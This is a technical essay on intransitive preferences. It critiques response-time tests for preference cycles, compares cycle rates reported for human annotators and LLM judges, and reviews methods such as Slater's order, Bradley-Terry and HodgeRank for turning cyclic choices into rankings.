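Nothing inside the integral is negative, so v(x,y) can't be negative either. The researcher doesn't need to know which strength goes with which time, or how the noise is distributed. The original theorem in *Time Will Tell* assumed that each option has a utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues extended it to any v(x,y), which allows the revealed preferences to form a cycle.

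### What a mixture of transitive orders would predict

Jim's advisor, who always picks the place closest to where she teaches that day, chooses A over B on two days out of three. Suppose the strength of her preference is the number of positions between the two places in that day's order:

| Day | Order | Choice between A and B | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | 1 |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | 2 |
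| Friday | C, A, B | A | 1 |

She chooses B less often than A, but faster, so the condition fails. Her average strength of preference for A over B is (1 − 2 + 1)/3 = 0, and the same is true of the other two pairs.

The same reasoning applies to any mixture of transitive orders with scores. At any moment, the score differences around a cycle add up to zero, so their averages do too and can't all be positive. If speed depends only on the strength of preference, such a mixture therefore can't pass the test for a whole cycle.

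But suppose the advisor instantly recognizes the nearest place and has to think only when it isn't one of the two options. Between A and B, she quickly picks A on Monday and B on Wednesday, and slowly picks A on Friday. Within a short time limit she picks A and B equally often, and within a longer one she picks A more often. The condition therefore holds for A over B, and likewise for B over C and C over A. Her response times would reveal a cycle even though her order is transitive every day. The theorem rules this out by assuming that a slightly stronger preference always produces a slightly faster answer, even when both answers are nearly instant.

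### Two participants

Two participants in the experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues illustrate the test. The gambles ranged from a 29% chance of winning $500 to a 41% chance of winning $400, and each participant saw every pair 20 times.

| Participant | Choice | Share of answers | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | $500 over $475 | 55% | holds |
| 26 | $475 over $450 | 80% | holds |
| 26 | $450 over $500 | 60% | fails |
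| 27 | $400 over $425 | 65% | holds |
| 27 | $425 over $450 | 90% | holds |
| 27 | $450 over $400 | 60% | holds |

Both people violated weak stochastic transitivity. Participant 26's cycle is inconclusive because $450 was not ahead of $500 at every time limit. In participant 27's cycle, the more often chosen option was ahead at every time limit for all three pairs, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that this person's preference is cyclic. Participant 27's shares also add up to 2.15, above the triangle inequality's limit of 2, while participant 26's add up to 1.95.

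### Results from the two experiments

In the experiment by Davis-Stober and colleagues, 60 people made 960 choices each. They saw 20 pairs of gambles 12 times in each of four conditions, with the odds shown as pie charts or bars and with or without a four-second limit. In the experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people made 200 choices each while lying in a brain scanner. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to triples and to longer loops of gambles. The table gives averages across people:

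| Measure | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a revealed preference | 56.67% | 77.00% |
| Loops in which every preference was revealed | 20.82% | 54.25% |
| Share of those fully revealed loops that were cycles | 19.24% | 13.83% |
| Share of all loops that violated weak transitivity | 20.77% | 15.42% |
| Share of those violations that the test confirmed | 19.24% | 39.58% |

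In the Davis-Stober column, 19.24% is both the share of fully revealed loops that were cycles and the share of weak transitivity violations that passed the test. The two shares match because fully revealed loops and violations happened to be about equally common. Confirmed cycles made up only about 4% of all loops in the Davis-Stober data and 7% or 8% in the Kalenscher data.

Cycles were almost as common among the fully revealed loops as violations of weak transitivity were among all loops. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues take this as only suggestive evidence that the unconfirmed violations may be as real as the confirmed ones. But removing cycles caused by noise should have lowered the rate noticeably, so the result could also mean that the test removes few of them.

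### Sampling error

The theorem applies to an annotator's true choice probabilities and response-time distributions, but the researchers estimated these from 12 or 20 answers per pair. They smoothed each person's response times into curves and checked whether the same option stayed ahead throughout. This procedure has no significance test, so an option that stays ahead by chance counts as preferred.

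This kind of luck is common. Suppose an annotator is indifferent between x and y, and is equally quick to pick either. Put the answers in order from fastest to slowest and keep a running score. The condition holds if one option is never behind. With 20 answers this happens 35% of the time, and with 12 answers it happens 45% of the time. (Smoothing the curves would change these figures somewhat.)

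If an annotator is indifferent among three options and answers each pair 20 times, all three preferences will seem to be revealed in about 4% of triples, and a quarter of those triples will be cycles. Among fully revealed loops of four and five options, 12.5% and 6.25% would be cycles. Depending on the mix of loop lengths, people with no preferences might therefore produce shares as high as the reported 19.24% and 13.83%.

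The overall frequency of confirmed cycles is better evidence for cyclic preferences. With 12 answers per pair, indifference would produce confirmed cycles in only about 2% of triples, compared with 4% in the data. With 20 answers, it would produce them in about 1%, compared with 7% or 8% in the data. But people with some firm preferences can produce more false cycles than people with none. Suppose an annotator picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but is evenly split between A and C. With 20 answers per pair, the test would confirm a false cycle about 14% of the time. To estimate how many of the confirmed cycles are false, researchers could simulate transitive people with realistic choice probabilities and run the same test on them.

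Participant 27's cycle has the same weakness. The choices in its three pairs split 13 to 7, 18 to 2 and 12 to 8. If this person's speed had been unrelated to which gamble they picked, a cycle with these splits would still have passed all three checks 17% of the time.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if the noise is symmetric, as in the Bradley-Terry model, every true preference satisfies the condition. In the Davis-Stober data, 43% of pairs didn't satisfy it, so either the noise was often asymmetric or the estimates were imprecise. Imprecise estimates can make a true preference fail the condition or a false one satisfy it.

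Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their count a lower bound on the number of cyclic preferences, since some inconclusive cycles may also be real. It would be a lower bound only if there were no false confirmations. In the Davis-Stober data, the ten loops with the most violations all came from the set of gambles whose prizes were closest together, where near-ties are most likely. One wrong preference can also create several false cycles, because five gambles can form 37 different loops and each pair belongs to 15 of them.

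### The other assumptions

The theorem assumes that noise averages to zero, so an error that always goes in the same direction, such as overlooking the same flaw every time, counts as part of the preference. The true-and-error model has the same limitation.

The theorem also assumes that the distribution of preference strength has no gaps. An annotator whose strength was always exactly 1 or −2 would violate this assumption. A little random variation would fill the gap, so this is probably the least important assumption.

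Laboratory experiments give considerable support to the assumption that stronger preferences produce faster answers. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) describes one test with 31 people and 17 snacks. Researchers used each person's choices between the snacks and one reference snack to predict that person's choices between the other pairs. When those choices alone did not imply an order for a pair, response times predicted about 65% of the answers correctly, which is better than chance but makes speed only a rough guide to strength of preference.

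Benkert and colleagues also point out that the link between strength of preference and speed must be the same for both options. An annotator may have an impulse to pick the longer reply and need time to overcome it. *Time Will Tell* acknowledges that such impulses complicate the usual pattern of slow errors. In drift-diffusion models, a person gathers evidence until there is enough to choose. These models can represent a similar bias, since someone who starts closer to choosing x will pick x faster without liking it more. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) covers a version in which the starting point varies.

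Distraction is less of a problem if it only slows people down. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found no significant difference in confirmed cycles between the first and second halves of the sessions. In the Kalenscher experiment, people chose the plainly worse gamble in about 22% of the filler questions that included one. Those who did so more often didn't have significantly more confirmed cycles, but with 30 people, a correlation had to exceed about 0.36 to be significant.

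### Does this settle the debate?

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that their approach settles the debate and that no model of transitive preferences with noise can explain the confirmed cycles. The theorem supports this for data that satisfy its assumptions and contain no sampling error, but not for a particular person who answered each question 12 or 20 times.

Sampling error is also one of the main objections to earlier evidence for cyclic preferences. If an annotator has one stable order and makes mistakes on fewer than half the questions about each pair, the majority answers will be right once enough answers are collected, even without response times. The theorem doesn't remove the difficulty of collecting that many. Response times add more when noise is lopsided or the annotator's order changes, because even unlimited choices could then be misleading.

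Not all other researchers have accepted the claim. Benkert and colleagues repeat the conclusion in a 2026 revision of their paper, but one of them, Nick Netzer, helped develop the original theorem. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* still describes violations of transitivity as "rare and subject to debate". In January 2026, EconPapers' *Details about Carlos Alós-Ferrer* listed the study only as a working paper, while the original theorem appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021.

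A reanalysis with margins of error would be more convincing. Benkert and colleagues test similar conditions with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data. They start by assuming that the condition holds and look for evidence against it. To confirm a cycle, a researcher would need to start from the opposite assumption, as Toyoda does when testing weak transitivity.

### What an annotation project would need

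An annotation project would need to record how long each answer took and show each pair many times. Three replies form three pairs, so 20 answers per pair would mean 60 answers, and even that is probably too few for a firm conclusion about one annotator, based on the calculations above. Copying from memory is a problem here too, because a mistake that an annotator quickly repeats would look like a strong preference.

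Reading time is probably the biggest obstacle to using response times this way. People took about 1.5 seconds on average to choose between gambles in the Kalenscher experiment and 2 seconds in the Davis-Stober sessions without a time limit. Two chatbot replies can take a minute or more to read, so a half-second difference caused by the strength of a preference would be hard to detect.

The test is too lenient if the time an annotator takes is unrelated to which reply they pick, because F_x(t) and F_y(t) are then the same and the condition reduces to p(x,y) ≥ 1/2. With enough answers, every majority preference would pass, including those that form cycles. A project should therefore first check that its annotators answer more slowly on pairs where they often change their minds than on pairs where they nearly always pick the same reply.

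Short options, such as single sentences or images, would help. For longer replies, the project could let annotators read both before the buttons appear and start timing when they do, though some annotators will have decided by then. The project should also vary which reply appears on the left, in case annotators press one button faster than the other. To adjust for differences in general speed, Benkert and colleagues divide each response time by the same person's time on a simple baseline question.

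Estimating only the strength of a preference from response times requires weaker assumptions. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them to train reward models, and its only assumption about response times is that stronger preferences produce faster answers. But it also assumes that preferences roughly follow a utility function, so it can't be used to find out whether they are cyclic.

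## Cycles in judgments of AI-written text

An annotator's judgments can form a cycle only if the annotator compares every pair among at least three replies to the same prompt. Many human preference datasets lack such comparisons. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines three of these datasets into 1.3 million comparisons of long answers to questions. The largest of the three, SHP-2, contains answers that people posted on sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange. If a later answer has a higher score from readers' votes than an earlier one, SHP-2 records the later answer as preferred. These labels follow the order of the scores, so they can never form a cycle, whatever the individual voters thought.

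The same is true of SummEval, a collection of automatic summaries that Gupta and Kumar (2026) used to test language models in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*. SummEval's human data are average scores, not comparisons.

| Data set | How people judged | Could one person's cycle appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | One vote between two models' answers | No, because a vote covers only one pair |
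| SHP-2 | Readers' votes gave each answer a total score | No, because scores form an order |
| SummEval | Three people scored each summary from 1 to 5 | No, because scores form an order |
| TASTE | Designers compared four AI-generated images in all six pairs | Yes, but the released data contain none |

TASTE comes closest to measuring a cycle rate for individual people, but its annotators were designers who judged images and could remember their earlier answers. These data sets therefore don't show how often one person's judgments of AI-written text form a cycle. Researchers know more about cycles in the judgments of language models, which can compare every pair at little expense.

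### Replies of similar quality

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions with stored replies from many chatbots. For each instruction, the judge compared the replies of three chatbots in all pairs. It saw each pair in both orders, twice per order, and Xu and colleagues averaged the resulting probabilities. The table shows how often those averages broke transitivity:

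| Chatbots | Gaps in quality | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | Both large | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | Small, then large | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | Large, then small | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | Both small | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-4-Turbo's rate of cycles doubled when all three chatbots were close in quality. Mistakes around one stable order would produce this pattern, because close comparisons are harder. Repeating the comparisons wouldn't be a good way to check this explanation, because Xu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. The judge would give nearly the same answer each time, so a cycle caused by a misreading would recur. A person who answers repeated questions from memory creates the same problem.

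GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rates are close to the 25% expected from random choices. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its preferences depended on which reply came first, so averaging the two orders often left almost no preference. Order effects don't explain all cycles, since GPT-4-Turbo produced some on instructions where swapping the replies changed none of its preferences.

Changing the prompt didn't help much. Giving the judge a checklist of things to look for made cycles slightly less common. Asking it to reason step by step or letting it declare ties made cycles more common.

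The cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's individual judgments also disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions. They compared 20 chatbots, which form 1,140 sets of three, and found no cycle in the average win rates.

A count of cycles treats a preference of 51% like one of 99%, so Xu and colleagues added a second measure. They used the Bradley-Terry model to predict each probability from the other two, then measured how far the predictions were from the judge's actual probabilities. This measure also rose as the chatbots got closer in quality, from 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo. However, a perfectly transitive judge can still score above zero, because the Bradley-Terry model is stricter than transitivity.

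### Why published rates differ

Jahan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, from 2024, and Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. They asked each question three times and used the majority answer. The models violated transitivity at these rates:

| Judge | Transitivity violations | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 68.3% |

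The violation rates differ by a factor of three, but the judges agreed with the human labels almost equally often. A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle. GPT-4o leaned towards longer answers, picking them in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with the human label.

These rates may also be higher than the usual way of counting would give. Jahan and colleagues call a set of three answers (a triple) untestable if the first two comparisons already rule out a cycle. For example, if B beats both A and C, no result between A and C can create a cycle. If the reported rates leave out all untestable triples, random choices would produce a rate of 50%, not 25%. Two thirds of a transitive judge's triples would also be left out, because B is the middle option in only a third of them. On that assumption,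 the three rates correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

Many of the answers that Jahan and colleagues tested may not be AI-written. About 70% of the 5,074 comparisons they sampled came from SHP-2, which consists of forum posts. Forum posts probably make up an even larger share of the triples, because a transitivity test needs three answers to the same question and a Chatbot Arena vote provides only two.

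Counting rules can also raise a rate much further. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports inconsistency rates of 24.3% for GPT-4o and 15.2% for Llama 3.1 70B, two models from 2024. Each rate is the share of five-reply sets that contain at least one contradiction, and each set has ten triples where one could occur. Most of the contradictions involve ties, which the paper counts, as Kułakowski's index does. It records a tie whenever the judge changes its answer when the order of the replies is swapped.

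Adding up the judge's probabilities for the two orders and taking the most likely outcome instead cut the rates by more than two thirds, to 6.0% for GPT-4o and 4.4% for Llama. GPT-4o's rate was still the higher one. Its 24.3% here and its 4.7% in the study by Jahan and colleagues are therefore estimates of different quantities and do not conflict.

### Documents with many cycles

Gupta and Kumar had four models judge eight summaries of each of 30 articles. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, all from 2024, and Mistral Small 3.1, from 2025. For each article, each model compared all 28 pairs of summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and made every comparison three times.

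On average, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge and the criterion, but 33% to 67% of articles had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar conclude that inconsistency is widespread despite the low averages.

Much of this contrast arises because each article has many triples. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so an average of 0.8% means about 0.45 cycles per article. If those cycles fell on articles at random, about 36% of articles would have at least one. Llama on coherence, the judge with that average, had at least one cycle in 33% of articles. A single mistaken choice between two summaries that are far apart in the judge's order can also create up to six cycles, so an article with several cycles may contain only one mistake.

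Mistral's coherence judgments are a better example of a misleading average. On average, 4.1% of an article's triples were cyclic, but the cycles were unevenly distributed. Mistral produced about 69 in total. If these had been spread randomly across the articles, 90% of articles would have had at least one, but only half did. One article had 17 cycles, which is 30.4% of its triples and gives a zeta of 0.15. Coin tossing would produce 14 cycles on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so Mistral's choices for that article provide no evidence of an underlying order.

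Some criteria also seem to produce more cycles because the summaries hardly differ on them. Llama's judgments of fluency contained a cycle for 67% of articles, twice the share for coherence. Gupta and Kumar note that the summaries are uniformly fluent. But this explanation doesn't fit Mistral, whose highest average was for coherence, on which the summaries vary more.

Gupta and Kumar call the cycles "sparse noise" in one place and "not random noise" in another. The number of cycles alone can't show which description is right, but their data could help because they asked every question three times. If the same cycles recurred more often than expected from the rate at which judges reversed their answers, independent slips would be an unlikely explanation.

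### What happens as the number of options grows

Adding options creates more triples, but under some models most of the new triples are very unlikely to be cyclic. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) proves this for a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced scores.

A cycle among three of these options becomes exponentially less likely as they get further apart in the order, so nearly all cycles involve options that are close together. The number of close triples grows in proportion to n, the number of options, but the total number of triples grows in proportion to n³. The cyclic share of triples therefore shrinks roughly as 1/n².

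For example, if each score is one point above the next, an option beats its nearest rival 73% of the time:

| Options | Triples | Expected cycles | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 12.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.7 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 120 | 2.7 | 2.2% |
| 30 | 4,060 | 10.8 | 0.27% |
| 100 | 161,700 | 39 | 0.02% |

The three models that *Can LLMs Rank?* tested behaved differently. Two were Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both from 2024, and the third was an early 2025 version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They compared homeless households or emergency patients, not AI-written text, in sets of 325 to 698. Zeta ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so about 2% to 5% of triples were cyclic, and this share stayed roughly constant as the sets grew.

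*Can LLMs Rank?* takes this as evidence that the models' inconsistency doesn't depend on distance in the way the Bradley-Terry model requires. But the comparison depends heavily on the options being evenly spaced. With a fixed gap of one point between neighboring options, the best of 100 is 99 points above the worst, and every new option widens the range. New patients, or new replies to a prompt, are more likely to fall within the existing range.

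If the scores are random draws from a fixed range, the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same share of cycles however many options there are: about 5% for a range of 8 points and about 2% for a range of 15. The observed rates are therefore evidence against evenly spaced scores with a fixed gap, but not against the Bradley-Terry model in general.

Some of the cycles may simply result from mistakes in stating or interpreting the decisions. The models occasionally named one case as their decision but gave an explanation that favored the other. A second language model then had to determine which case to count as the choice, and it could also have made mistakes.

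*Can LLMs Rank?* also says that if zeta is low, no amount of extra data will fix the problem. That is right if the extra data are new pairs. If the cycles come from random mistakes, though, asking about the same pairs again and taking the majority answer should remove many of them.

### Several orders in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's cycles come from switching between several transitive orders. They tested seven open-weight models, ranging from 2024 (Qwen 2.5 14B) to 2026 (Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B). The models compared jokes, the potential victims of a runaway car, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. None of these tasks involved judging AI-written text.

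Chawla and colleagues first checked whether one score per item could explain the choices. Their test works as follows:

1. Sort the 50 items by average win rate.
2. For every three items in that order, measure how far the first item's win rate against the third falls short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires. Average the shortfalls.
3. Fit a curve that turns the gap between two items' average win rates into a choice probability. The curve can have any shape, as long as a larger gap never lowers the probability.
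4. Simulate 1,000 data sets from the curve and compare their shortfalls with the real one.

The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases. This was still true when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and order of the items fixed, but the size of the excess varied greatly. The typical excess was only 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations and 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car.

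They conclude that no single order can explain the choices, but the test doesn't support a conclusion that strong. An annotator with one stable order can violate strong transitivity if some pairs are harder to compare than others, as with the child choosing between a pony and two bicycles. The test result is evidence against a model in which each item has one score and every pair has the same kind of noise.

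Their alternative is a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own set of scores. The mixture assumes that, for each answer, one set is selected at random and the language model then either chooses according to those scores or picks either option with equal probability. To check the mixture, Chawla and colleagues fitted it to four fifths of the pairs and predicted the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until they had predicted every pair. In most cases it predicted at least as well as a single set of scores, with the largest gains for the runaway car and the half-lives.

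Sometimes the orders look like different factual errors rather than different values. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but two of the orders fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about population, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third, and the most common order put it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". The model seems to be wrong about Denver in two different ways, and taking more samples would only measure the mixture of errors more precisely.

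The mixture also leaves some of the inconsistency unexplained. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had essentially one order. One of these was OLMo 3 on half-lives, where the excess shortfall was almost 8 percentage points, among the largest in the study. A single order of the fitted kind can't produce that excess, so it must have another cause, such as pairs that differ in difficulty or a truly cyclic preference.

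The mixture's better predictions don't rule out cyclic preferences in the other cases either, because Chawla and colleagues compared it only with single-score models. The triangle inequality would be a more direct test. Every mixture of this kind satisfies it, so a clear violation in a model's choice probabilities would show that the mixture was wrong.

### From models to people

The effect of closeness probably applies to people too, since any annotator who makes more mistakes on close comparisons should produce more cycles among similar replies. Projects often collect such replies by sampling the same chatbot several times. The cycle rates are much less likely to generalize, because they vary several-fold between language models given the same task, and the judges in these studies are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

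A person can remember their first two answers and adjust the third to fit them, but a language model that answers each question in a separate conversation can't. The lack of cycles in TASTE may partly reflect this, and a low rate of human cycles measured in the same way wouldn't show that people are more consistent judges than language models.

If a language model makes each comparison in a separate conversation, with the same prompt and settings, its answers are independent draws with fixed probabilities. Researchers can then test the triangle inequality without worrying about tiredness or learning, and can collect hundreds of answers per pair. The true-and-error model is a poor choice here, because a language model that picks a new order for every answer could appear to have a constant cyclic preference, as Jim's advisor did.

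People's answers are less likely to be independent, since some participants in Birnbaum's experiments kept one order for many questions. Even if the mixture explanation is right for language models, people's cycles may arise differently.

A study of human annotators could adapt the TASTE design to text. Each annotator would compare every pair among three or four replies to the same prompt, with questions about other prompts in between to discourage copying earlier answers. They would later answer the same questions again.

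## Turning cyclic choices into a ranking

Many projects need a ranking from each annotator even when the choices contain cycles. The standard methods don't always agree. Take the five replies from earlier, where the annotator always prefers the reply that comes first in the alphabet, except that E beats A:

| Method | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Reverse the fewest answers | A, B, C, D, E |
| Count wins | A and B tied, then C, then D and E tied |
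| Fit a Bradley-Terry model | A and B tied, then C, then D and E tied |

### What each method does with the odd answer

Slater's order is the one that contradicts the fewest answers. All three cycles include the choice of E over A, and no other choice is in more than one of them, so reversing that answer is the only way to remove every cycle with a single change. Computer scientists use the term "minimum feedback arc set" for the smallest set of answers that must be reversed to remove every cycle.

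This method treats E over A as a mistake, so it suits an annotator with one stable order. If the error rate e is the same for every pair and below 50%, an order that contradicts k of the ten answers has likelihood eᵏ(1 − e)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, so the order that contradicts the fewest answers has the highest likelihood. That order may still be far from certain. With an error rate of 10% and all 120 orders equally likely beforehand, ABCDE has a probability of about 61%. Most of the rest is split among the four orders that swap two adjacent items in ABCDE.

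Several orders can also tie for best. If C beats A but E doesn't, the only cycle is among A, B and C, and reversing any one of its three answers removes it. ABCDE, BCADE and CABDE then fit the answers equally well.

Counting wins gives the odd answer the same weight as any other. That answer takes one win from A, which then ties with B, and gives one to E, which then ties with D. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), counting wins is the norm in sports tournaments where everyone plays the same schedule.

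Win counts make most sense if the annotator's order changes. If each choice follows one of several transitive orders, an option's expected number of wins is the average number of options ranked below it, so counting wins ranks the options by average position. For Jim's advisor, all three places tie, which is a fair average but doesn't show that she has a clear favorite every day.

The Bradley-Terry model gives the same ties. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) explains that the best-fitting scores make each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. The scores here are about 1.01 for A and B, 0 for C, and −1.01 for D and E. These scores give E a 12% chance of beating A, so the odd answer, E over A, counts as an upset. If A had beaten E, no best-fitting scores would exist, because A would have won every comparison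 and raising its score would always improve the fit.

If the annotator skips some pairs, the Bradley-Terry model and a simple win count can rank the replies differently, because only the model accounts for which replies each one was compared with.

### Reversing the least certain answers

Repeated answers show which choices are firm. Suppose the annotator answers each pair three times. They choose E over A every time, A over each of B, C and D only two times out of three, and the earlier letter every time in the other six pairs. Slater's method, applied to the majority answers, still gives ABCDE, but it now overrides the unanimous choice of E over A.

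Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, propose a method that protects unanimous answers:

1. Accept every unanimous answer. Here, that gives B over C, C over D, D over E, and E over A, among others.
2. Add everything that follows by transitivity, which puts B, C and D above A.
3. Go through the remaining majority answers from the most to the least lopsided. Accept each one unless it contradicts the order so far, and again add whatever follows.

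The result is BCDEA. Singh (1976), in *A Note on Paired Comparison Rankings*, takes a similar approach but gives each order a total penalty. Each pair that the order ranks against the majority answer adds (wins − losses)² divided by the number of answers for that pair, so a 3–0 result adds 3 and a 2–1 result adds 1/3.

| Order | Majority answers overridden | Individual answers contradicted | Singh's penalty |
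|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDE | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| BCDEA | 3 | 6 | 1 |

If the error rate is the same for every pair, the two orders are equally likely, since each contradicts six of the 30 answers. If some pairs are harder than others, the close results are more likely to be wrong, which favors BCDEA. Counting wins gives a third order, BCADE, so A comes first, third or last depending on the method. *Can LLMs Rank?* argues that the ranking depends more on the method when there are more cycles, and that this dependence is unfair to people when the ranking decides their place in a queue for housing or treatment.

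Maas and colleagues developed their method for patients with throat cancer, who compared treatment outcomes that traded life expectancy against quality of speech. One patient's majority answers linked all 12 outcomes in a single cycle. The method overrode four of these answers, the fewest possible. But it can go wrong in extreme cases. In one example, an option narrowly loses to 99 others but beats the top option by a slightly larger margin, and the method ranks it first.

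If the unanimous answers form a cycle, Maas and colleagues stop and recommend reconsidering the data, because the preference may really be cyclic. The cycle could also have arisen by chance. They simulated annotators who followed a Bradley-Terry model and so had no cyclic preferences. With 15 options, the unanimous answers still formed a cycle in 10% of cases with three answers per pair and in 1% with five.

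### Finding the best order among many options

A computer can easily check all 120 orders of five replies, but thirty replies have about 2.7 × 10³² orders. Finding the order that reverses the fewest choices is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every large set. However, polynomial-time algorithms can come as close to the optimum as the user wants (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026, *Tournament Ranking*). The problem is easier when the choices are nearly consistent, and *Faster FAST(Feedback Arc Set in Tournaments)* (2009) gives an exact algorithm for cases that need few reversals.

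Analysts can often shrink the problem first. If C beats A and E does not beat A, then A, B and C all beat D and E, so only the order of the first three is in doubt. Analysts can also look for cycles that have no pair in common. Each of these cycles needs its own reversal, so if there are four, any order requires at least four reversals, and an order that requires only four is optimal.

A simple approximation is to sort the options by number of wins, break ties by the direct choice between the tied options, and then move single options up or down as long as this reduces the number of answers the ranking contradicts. In the original example, A beat B and D beat E, so the first two steps already give ABCDE.

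The exact answer may not be worth much extra effort. Gupta and Kumar used each language model's judgments of coherence to rank eight summarization systems and compared the results with a human ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Judge | Win counts or Bradley-Terry | Fewest reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.571 | 0.643 |
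| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.714 | 0.643 |

Eight systems form 28 pairs, so changing the order of one pair changes tau by 0.071. Compared with counting wins, the exact method therefore got one more pair right for Llama, one fewer for GPT-4o-mini, and the same number for the other two. Gupta and Kumar attribute this to there being too few cycles for reversals to matter. The rankings also combined judgments of 30 articles, so many of the cycles had probably averaged out already. Mistral had the most cycles on coherence, but its agreement with people was equally poor under all five methods tested. Gupta and Kumar recommend using cycles to identify articles that a person should check.

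### HodgeRank

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, proposed a method, now called HodgeRank, that avoids the search for the best order and also measures how well a ranking fits. Let Y(x,y) be 1 if the annotator picks x over y and −1 if the annotator picks y. The method finds the scores that minimize the sum of

[s(x) − s(y) − Y(x,y)]²

over all the pairs the annotator compared. Each answer then splits into two parts:

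Y(x,y) = [s(x) − s(y)] + R(x,y)

The first part fits a ranking. The second part, R, is cyclic, so each option's gains and losses within it cancel out. Jiang and colleagues call the size of R a "certificate of reliability" because a large cyclic part is a reason to distrust the ranking.

If the annotator compared every pair once, an option's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of options. In a single three-option cycle, every option has one win and one loss, so every score is zero:

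| Answer | Y | Part that fits a ranking | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C over A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The choices are 100% cyclic, measured by the sum of squares, and the scores give a three-way tie.

Choices that follow a perfect order also leave a cyclic part. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, the scores are 2/3, 0 and −2/3. The gap between A and C is 4/3, but the choice between them is recorded as 1, because a forced choice doesn't record how much better A is. The differences between the score gaps and the recorded choices make up 11% of the sum of squares for these three replies, and 31% for thirty replies in perfect order.

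For the five replies with E over A, the cyclic share is 68%, even though only one answer is odd. With five options and one answer per pair, the share is always 20% plus 16 percentage points per cycle, so it is equivalent to the number of cycles. HodgeRank therefore adds nothing here to the win counts and zeta, and it exaggerates the odd answer for the same reason zeta does.

HodgeRank is more useful when pairs are missing. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, but the annotator never compared A with C or B with D. The count of circular triads is zero because no three items were all compared with one another. HodgeRank still shows that the choices are entirely cyclic.

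It can also use the strength of a preference. If Y is the logarithm of the odds of choosing x over y, the cyclic part is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model fits. But the cyclic part can then be large even when there is no cycle. For example, the probabilities 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 from the discussion of stochastic transitivity give the order x, y, z, yet the cyclic share is 40%.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that if the inconsistencies are mostly in three-option loops, the ranking is unreliable for neighboring options but reliable for options that are far apart. The five replies are a counterexample. Their cyclic part comes entirely from three-option loops, because every pair has an answer, but the odd answer is between the first and last replies.

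They also gave no formal rule for how large a cyclic part is too large. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, provide a test that compares the observed size of the cyclic part with what random error alone would produce if the scores were right. They designed it mainly for answers that record how much better one option is, and they discuss how to extend it to forced choices. A significant result shows that one score per option doesn't fit the data, but it doesn't prove that there is a cycle.

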